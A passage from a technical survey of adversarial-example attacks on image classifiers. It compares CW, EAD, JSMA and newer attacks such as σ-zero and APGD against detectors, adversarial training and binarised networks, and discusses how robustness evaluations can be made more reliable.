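Each $R_j$ is a reformer, each $D_j$ is a detector and each $\tau_j$ is that detector's threshold. The search adjusts $c$ and $d$ together. With $\kappa$ at only 1, the targeted examples got past the defender's separately trained MagNet in 99% of attempts on MNIST and 100% on CIFAR-10. The average L2 distance rose from 1.64 to 2.25 on MNIST and from 0.30 to 0.45 on CIFAR-10. The 10% that Lu and colleagues report for CW on MNIST therefore measures what an uninformed attacker can do and is weak evidence of how hard MagNet is to bypass.

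#### When the defence has no slope

Reduced colour depth is harder to include in the gradient calculation because rounding has a slope of zero almost everywhere. In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) left it out. They ran CW on the original and the smoothed image together, checked each intermediate image against the full detector, and restarted from random points. This untargeted attack succeeded on every image, with average L2 distances of 4.76 on MNIST and 0.60 on CIFAR-10, up from 1.38 and 0.21 without a defence.

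Xu and colleagues repeated the MNIST attack on their own classifier, with a threshold of 0.0029 instead of the 0.3076 that He and colleagues had used. The success rate fell to 68% for untargeted attacks, 44% for attacks targeting the next label and 24% for those targeting the least likely label. When they clipped every change to 0.3, at most 1% of the attacks still worked. An attack optimised within that limit might do better, but this would be difficult because a change of 0.3 can't move a black or white pixel across the 1-bit cutoff.

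They also varied the cutoff at random, which reduced the three rates to 17%, 16% and 8%. An attacker who optimised against three cutoffs at once raised them to 46.5%, 34.5% and 28.5%. Many of the resulting images looked suspicious or unrecognisable.

CW therefore gets past a detector or filter when the attacker can express the defence as a loss term with a usable gradient, or can find a substitute that has one and test the results against the real defence. The attack may still have to change the input more than it would without the defence, and on MNIST the change is sometimes large enough for people to notice.

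### How well JSMA and EAD would adapt

EAD should adapt as easily as CW. Its gradient step works on any smooth objective, so the attacker can add the detector's term to that step and leave the shrink-and-threshold step unchanged. Neither Sharma and Chen nor Lu and colleagues did this, so their EAD results probably understate what an informed attacker could achieve.

None of these studies adapted JSMA, which is harder to adapt because its search is greedy. An attacker could run it on the combined network with the extra "adversarial" class, but JSMA-Z would give that class no more weight than the eight other wrong labels, most of which don't matter. JSMA also never reverses a change, so if an early white pixel triggers the detector, the attack can only try to compensate by changing more pixels.

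Median smoothing is a particular problem for JSMA. Raising one pixel in a black area leaves a 3×3 median at zero, so five pixels in the window have to rise before the filtered image changes. JSMA would have to make all five changes at full size, and its scoring rule doesn't account for effects that appear only after that many changes. CW can raise the pixels gradually and adjust them later, and He and colleagues found that it beat the 3×3 filter on every MNIST image with no increase in distance.

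### Detectors since 2025

Researchers still test newer detectors on JSMA. *NCCR* (2025) reports AUROC, where 1 means perfect separation of normal and adversarial images and 0.5 is no better than guessing. In one MNIST test, its detector scored 0.954 on JSMA examples after training on JSMA, but only about 0.92 after training on other attacks. Two baseline methods scored higher, at 0.994 and 0.998. The paper attributes its detector's weaker results to JSMA changing only a few pixels, but heavily. *Deep learning models are vulnerable, but adversarial examples are even more vulnerable* (2025) reports that a different method detects JSMA examples with over 90% accuracy. Neither paper's JSMA results are strong evidence of robustness, because the 2017 detectors also caught nearly all JSMA examples, yet adapted CW attacks evaded them.

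## Adversarially trained networks and comparison with newer attacks

Adversarial training leaves the gradients usable and aims to increase the smallest change that fools the network. It is meant to protect only against changes up to a set size, such as an L-infinity distance of 0.3 on MNIST. CW and EAD set no fixed limit on the size of the change, so they can succeed on every image even if the network resists all changes within its limit. Testing that resistance with these attacks requires counting how many of their examples fall within the limit.

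### Scoring a minimum-distance attack at a fixed budget

One run of the attack on each image gives $d(x)$, the size of the smallest successful change it found. This distance is 0 if the network already mislabels the image and infinite if the attack fails. Images with $d(x) \leq \epsilon$ count as successes at a budget of $\epsilon$, and the share of remaining images is the network's robust accuracy at that budget. The same run gives the robust accuracy for every budget, whereas PGD needs a new run for each $\epsilon$.

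Suppose an attack on five images finds adversarial examples at L-infinity distances of 0, 0.22, 0.34, 0.41 and 0.55. It succeeds on all five, but only two of the examples are within a budget of 0.3, so the robust accuracy is 60%.

That 60% is an upper limit, since a better attack might find a smaller change for the third image. The limit is looser when the attack minimises a different distance from the one in the budget. For example, CW-L2 may return a change that moves one pixel by 0.5, even though a change with a larger L2 norm would have fooled the network without moving any pixel by more than 0.3. A positive $\kappa$ also loosens the limit, because the attack then has to go past the decision boundary.

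Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, ran EAD on an MNIST network trained to resist both L2 and L-infinity changes. EAD fooled the network on every image, but it changed 24 pixels or fewer on only 3.83% of images and 50 or fewer on 53.66%. Their own attack, σ-zero, directly minimises the number of changed pixels and succeeded within 24 pixels on 83.79% of images. At that budget, testing with EAD alone would have put the network's robust accuracy at 96%, when it was at most 16%.

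Medians can mislead as well. In the same experiments on ImageNet, EAD's median was 460 changed colour values on an undefended network but only 42 on one of the adversarially trained ones. This is more likely because the trained network mislabels more images before any attack, and those count as distance 0, than because training made it easier to attack. Within 24 changed values, EAD's success rate was 46.8% on the trained network and 35.4% on the undefended one, so the trained network's median fell just past a large group of images that needed little or no change.

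### Why protection under one distance may not carry over

Training at an L-infinity budget of 0.3 exposes an MNIST network to changes that move every pixel by up to 0.3. Such a change can have an L1 distance of 235 and an L2 distance of 8.4. Turning four black pixels white has an L1 distance of only 4 and an L2 distance of 2, but it moves each of those pixels by 1. This exceeds the budget, so the network was not trained to resist it.

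A gain under one distance can even come with a loss under another. Take two invented linear classifiers on which the attacker needs $w \cdot d = 2$, and ignore the limits on feature values:

| Weights | Smallest L-infinity change | Smallest L1 change |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 0.5 | 2 |
| (2, 0.5, 0, 0) | 0.8 | 1 |

The L-infinity distance is 2 divided by the sum of the weights, and the L1 distance is 2 divided by the largest weight. The second classifier is harder to fool with a small change to every feature, but easier to fool by changing a single feature.

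Results on CIFAR-10 are consistent with this. σ-zero had to change a median of 11 and 15 colour values on two networks trained against L-infinity or L2 changes, and 32 and 20 on two trained against L1 changes. The networks differ in other ways too, but the higher medians for L1 training make sense because an L1 budget allows large changes to a few features, so the training includes such changes.

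Chen and colleagues ran a small retraining test on MNIST, adding CW and EAD examples to the training data. Both attacks then needed larger changes but still succeeded in every attempt. Because neither attack had a limit on the size of its changes, the increase in size is more informative than the success rate.

### EAD and CW against the Mądry network

The best-known test of EAD against adversarial training is a transfer test. Mądry and colleagues had released an MNIST network trained with PGD and challenged others to fool it within the L-infinity budget used in training, 0.3. Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples*, removed that limit. They made adversarial examples by attacking three undefended networks of the same design jointly, then tested them on the defended network without using its gradients.

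They used 1,000 test images and ran EAD with $\beta = 0.01$, the largest value they tried. For PGD they searched budgets from 0.1 to 1 and reported the smallest one that gave the best success rate:

| Attack | Targeted: success | L2 | L-infinity | Untargeted: success | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 68.5% | 8.95 | 0.60 | 99.9% | 13.27 | 0.80 |
| CW, $\kappa = 10$ | 1.1% | 2.48 | 0.55 | 4.9% | 1.70 | 0.42 |
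| CW, $\kappa = 30$ | 69.4% | 4.86 | 0.87 | 71.3% | 3.70 | 0.76 |
| CW, $\kappa = 50$ | 92.9% | 8.04 | 0.99 | 99.1% | 5.60 | 0.94 |
| CW, $\kappa = 70$ | 34.8% | 10.88 | 0.99 | 99.0% | 8.10 | 0.99 |
| EAD, $\kappa = 10$ | 27.4% | 3.21 | 0.88 | 39.9% | 2.64 | 0.80 |
| EAD, $\kappa = 30$ | 85.8% | 5.18 | 1.00 | 94.5% | 4.19 | 0.97 |
| EAD, $\kappa = 50$ | 98.5% | 7.71 | 1.00 | 99.6% | 5.84 | 1.00 |
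| EAD, $\kappa = 70$ | 67.2% | 10.36 | 1.00 | 99.8% | 7.72 | 1.00 |

EAD succeeds more often than CW at every $\kappa$, though at $\kappa = 10$ it also makes larger changes by L2. In the untargeted case at $\kappa = 10$, it fooled the defended network 40% of the time with an L2 distance of 2.64, equivalent to turning about seven pixels from black to white. Much of this success comes from the L1 penalty. With $\beta = 0.0001$ at the same $\kappa$, the rate was only 5.7%, even though the average L1 distance was larger (23.5 against 19.2).

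These results don't contradict the original claim, because every average L-infinity distance in the table is well above the budget of 0.3. When Sharma and Chen retrained the network at that budget, it still labelled 91.14% of images correctly under a direct PGD attack within the budget. The training therefore did not fail, but their results show that L-infinity training leaves networks vulnerable to sparse changes, which is a fair criticism of the budget.

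The comparison with PGD is less convincing. With an L-infinity budget of 0.5 or more, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so PGD's 99.9% success rate at a budget of 0.8 isn't impressive. Sharma and Chen argue that EAD's images look far less distorted, which the L2 distances support, but they show only a few samples and report no test with human viewers.

EAD's targeted examples transferred more often when they were made against three networks together (85.8%) than against a single one (67.2%), at roughly the same L2 distance. The targeted results drop at $\kappa = 70$ only with the three networks, probably because a lead of 70 logits is harder to reach on several networks at once.

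Sharma and Chen tried training with larger budgets, from 0.4 to 1, but accuracy fell to 11.35% (10.28% in one case), even on unaltered images. The MNIST test set has 10,000 images, of which 1,135 are ones and 1,028 are sevens, so these networks had evidently learned to give the same answer for every image. At budgets of 0.5 or more, no training could do better against such attacks, because the attacker can turn every image uniform grey. This isn't possible at 0.4, so the training itself may have been at fault there.

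### Too few iterations

The Mądry result concerned the size of the change. An attack can also make a defence look strong by stopping too early, and Galloway, Taylor and Moussa (2017), in *Attacking Binarized Neural Networks*, give a clear example. In a binarised network, the hidden layers use only the values +1 and −1, which saves memory and computation on small devices. Galloway and colleagues suspected that such networks might also be hard to attack, and tested them on MNIST with targeted CW-L2. One version drew the binary weights of a layer at random each time it processed an image. These are the accuracies that remained:

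| Network | After 100 iterations | After 1,000 iterations |
|---|---|---|
| Full precision | zero, or 1.8% at best | 0% |
| Binarised | 22% | 19% |
| Binarised, with PGD training | 29% | 19% |
| Binarised at random | 71% | 38% |

After 100 iterations, PGD training seems to help the binarised network, and the random version seems to resist most attacks. By 1,000 iterations, the benefit of the training has disappeared and the random version has lost nearly half its accuracy. (PGD training barely helped the full-precision network, but Galloway and colleagues point out that L-infinity training makes no claim about L2 attacks.)

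The remaining 19% accuracy is probably due to the attack getting stuck rather than to real robustness. The attack had no limit on distance, and some image of the target class nearly always exists, so it should have been able to change almost every label. Galloway and colleagues suspect gradient masking. The plain binarised networks have logits about four times as large as usual, much like distilled networks, and their gradients change abruptly.

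Their transfer results also suggest that the binarised network's gradients misled the white-box attack. With the one-step gradient-sign attack at a budget of 0.3, the largest binarised network kept 78% accuracy when the attacker used the network's own gradients, but only 39% when the examples came from a substitute network, even though an attacker with less information should do worse. The full-precision network's accuracy was 17% and 73%, respectively. JSMA also had trouble with binarised networks, which Galloway and colleagues attribute to its use of logits and the noisy effect of changing pixels in pairs.

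The random version needs a different attack because the network changes slightly at each step of the optimiser. Averaging the loss over many random draws might well work, as it did when Carlini and Wagner attacked a detector based on dropout. Galloway and colleagues don't report trying this. Their long runs already took about a hundred times as long as training the networks, which helps explain why people stop at 100 iterations.

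### Where the three attacks stand now

AttackBench is the broadest comparison of gradient-based attacks. Cinà and colleagues published it at AAAI in April 2025, with a leaderboard they intend to keep updating. They ran untargeted attacks on five CIFAR-10 and four ImageNet networks, most of them defended, and allowed each attack 2,000 forward and backward passes per image.

Their score, called optimality, uses the whole curve of robust accuracy against budget. For each image, they take the smallest change that any of the attacks found, and combine these into an imaginary best attack. If $A$ is the area under an attack's curve, $A^*$ the area under the best attack's curve, $\rho$ the accuracy on unaltered images and $\epsilon_0$ the budget at which the best attack leaves nothing correct, the score is

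$$\frac{\rho\,\epsilon_0 - A}{\rho\,\epsilon_0 - A^*}$$

Suppose the network labels four images correctly, the smallest known changes are 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, and $\epsilon_0$ is 0.5. An attack that finds 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.8 has an area of 0.425, compared with 0.35 for the best attack. The first attack's score is $0.075/0.15$, or 50%, although it succeeded on every image.

Averaged over the five CIFAR-10 networks, the results were as follows:

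| Distance | Highest score | Standing of JSMA, CW and EAD |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | σ-zero, 98.4 | no result for JSMA or CW-L0 |
| L1 | PDPGD, 93.2 | EAD fifth, with 70 |
| L2 | DDN and APGD, 92.9 | CW-L2 outside the top five |
| L-infinity | APGD with several target labels, 97.6 | CW-L-infinity among the five worst |

EAD also ranked fifth under L1 on ImageNet, but its score of 90.7 was close to the leading attack's 98. It used only about 600 of its allowed passes and took less than a tenth of the leading attack's time, so it is still a reasonable choice when compute is limited.

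CW ranks low partly because Cinà and colleagues had to fit both the descent and the search for $c$ into 2,000 passes. The best CW-L2 version averaged about 82 and came within about three points of the highest score on three of the five networks.

The scores are easier to trust when an attack's success rate is close to 100% than when it often fails. One library's version of APGD made a single forward pass on the undefended CIFAR-10 network and took no gradient steps. By the formula it should score about zero, but its published L2 score is 66.2.

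#### What the newer attacks do differently

CW and EAD spend most of their computation searching for $c$. DDN (decoupling direction and norm) avoids this search because it has no $c$. At each step, it moves along the gradient and then rescales the whole change to a chosen L2 length. If the image fools the network, DDN uses a slightly shorter length for the next step, and otherwise a slightly longer one. The attack moves back and forth across the decision boundary and closes in on a small change in a single run.

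FMN, the fast minimum-norm attack, extends this idea to all four distances and uses the gradient to estimate how far away the boundary is. L1-APGD is a fixed-budget attack that concentrates each step on the features with the largest gradients, then projects the image back within both the L1 budget and the pixel range. To find the smallest change it needed, Cinà and colleagues doubled or halved the budget until they had one that worked and one that didn't, then ran a binary search between them.

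Nearly all the top attacks normalise or project the gradient, so the length of a step doesn't depend on the gradient's magnitude, and none of them keeps a fixed step size. EAD's step size decays, but EAD multiplies it by the raw gradient, so the first steps can be far too long or too short on a network with unusual logits.

σ-zero tackles the old problem that L0 has no useful slope. It replaces the count of changed features with a smooth function:

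$$\sum_i \frac{\delta_i^2}{\delta_i^2 + 0.001}$$

A change of 0.5 adds 0.996 to this sum, so it counts as almost one full feature, while a change of 0.01 adds only 0.09. The attack minimises the sum, divided by the number of features, plus a logit margin like CW's. This objective alone still leaves tiny changes to every feature, so after each step σ-zero resets every change below a threshold to zero. The threshold starts at 0.3, rises while the image fools the network, and falls when it doesn't.

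EAD also resets small changes, but its threshold stays at $\beta$ throughout. CW-L0 removes pixels for good, whereas σ-zero can bring a pixel back. These are some of the results from Cinà, Villani and colleagues on adversarially trained networks, counting colour values on CIFAR-10 and images already mislabelled as successes:

| | EAD: within 24 | within 50 | median | σ-zero: within 24 | within 50 | median |
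|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, trained against L2 and L-infinity | 3.83% | 53.66% | 49 | 83.79% | 99.98% | 16 |
| CIFAR-10, first L1-trained network | 13.01% | 13.23% | 800 | 38.60% | 73.02% | 32 |
| CIFAR-10, second L1-trained network | 24.21% | 24.78% | 768 | 55.42% | 82.92% | 20 |

With no limit on the number of changed features, EAD and σ-zero both succeeded on every image. On the CIFAR-10 networks, EAD's success rate barely changes between limits of 24 and 50 features, so most of its successes at small limits are probably images that the network already misclassified. EAD also used roughly 5,000 to 6,300 passes per image, compared with 2,000 for σ-zero. However, EAD doesn't minimise L0, and a larger $\beta$ or the L1 rule might have reduced the number of features it changed. The comparison leaves out JSMA and CW-L0, the two older attacks designed to change few features.

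### One attack, five libraries

AttackBench ran five libraries' versions of CW-L2 with the same allowance of passes. Here are the success rate and optimality score of each on three CIFAR-10 networks, the last two of them adversarially trained:

| Library | Undefended | Trained to generalise to unseen attacks | Trained with augmented data |
|---|---|---|---|
| CleverHans | 100% / 95.5 | 100% / 95.2 | 99.2% / 95.5 |
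| AdvLib | 100% / 96.0 | 100% / 81.3 | 99.9% / 94.4 |
| Foolbox | 100% / 95.8 | 100% / 77.0 | 100% / 94.4 |
| Adversarial Robustness Toolbox | 99.5% / 84.8 | 99.4% / 88.6 | 61.2% / 68.8 |
| Torchattacks | 100% / 65.3 | 100% / 44.8 | 72.9% / 84.4 |

On the middle network, every version succeeds on at least 99.4% of images, but the scores range from 44.8 to 95.2. Someone who used the weakest version would find much larger changes and greatly overestimate the network's robustness. AdvLib's version of CW-L-infinity is an even more extreme case on the same network, where it succeeded on every image but scored 0.6.

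Part of the difference between implementations arises because the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox computes the gradients of the two logits in CW's margin separately. This takes two backward passes instead of one, which leaves fewer steps when the total number of passes is fixed. The toolbox's EAD used 1,665 backward passes but only 334 forward passes, and scored 58 under L1 on the network trained with augmented data, while Foolbox's version scored 86.

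The newer attacks' scores also depend on the implementation. Under L1 on CIFAR-10, APGD scored 90.9 with the original code but about 26 with the Toolbox. The Toolbox starts the attack from five random points by default instead of one, so it runs out of passes before it can try smaller budgets. Under L2 on ImageNet, APGD scored 36.2 with the original code, which used the cross-entropy loss, and 95.9 with AdvLib, which used a ratio of logit differences. Even for one of the best attacks of 2025, the choice of loss mattered more than most of the differences between attacks.

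A defence paper should name the attack library, its version and the settings, and report distances as well as success rates. Cinà and colleagues also advise testing new defences on attacks other than the usual ones, which can make a network look more robust than it is.

### Vision transformers and vision-language models

Most of these networks are convolutional, but the σ-zero experiments also tested EAD on a vision transformer adversarially trained on ImageNet. On 1,000 images, EAD always succeeded when it could change any number of colour values, but it changed a median of 572, while σ-zero needed a median of 23. EAD's success rate barely rose from 32.8% within 24 changed values to 33.5% within 50, as on the L1-trained CIFAR-10 networks, where it was also nearly flat. EAD's gradients evidently still work on this kind of network, but EAD gives a poor estimate of how few values an attacker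 has to change.

There is less evidence for vision-language models, which answer questions about images in text. Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, describe CW as a strong benchmark for defences, but they attacked LLaVA-1.5 and Llama 3.2 Vision with untargeted PGD. Llama's accuracy started lower and fell less under attack. These results don't show how well CW or EAD would work on such models. Neither attack carries over directly, because both need a margin between one target label and the rest, whereas a written answer is a sequence of words, each with its own set of logits, and several different answers may be correct.
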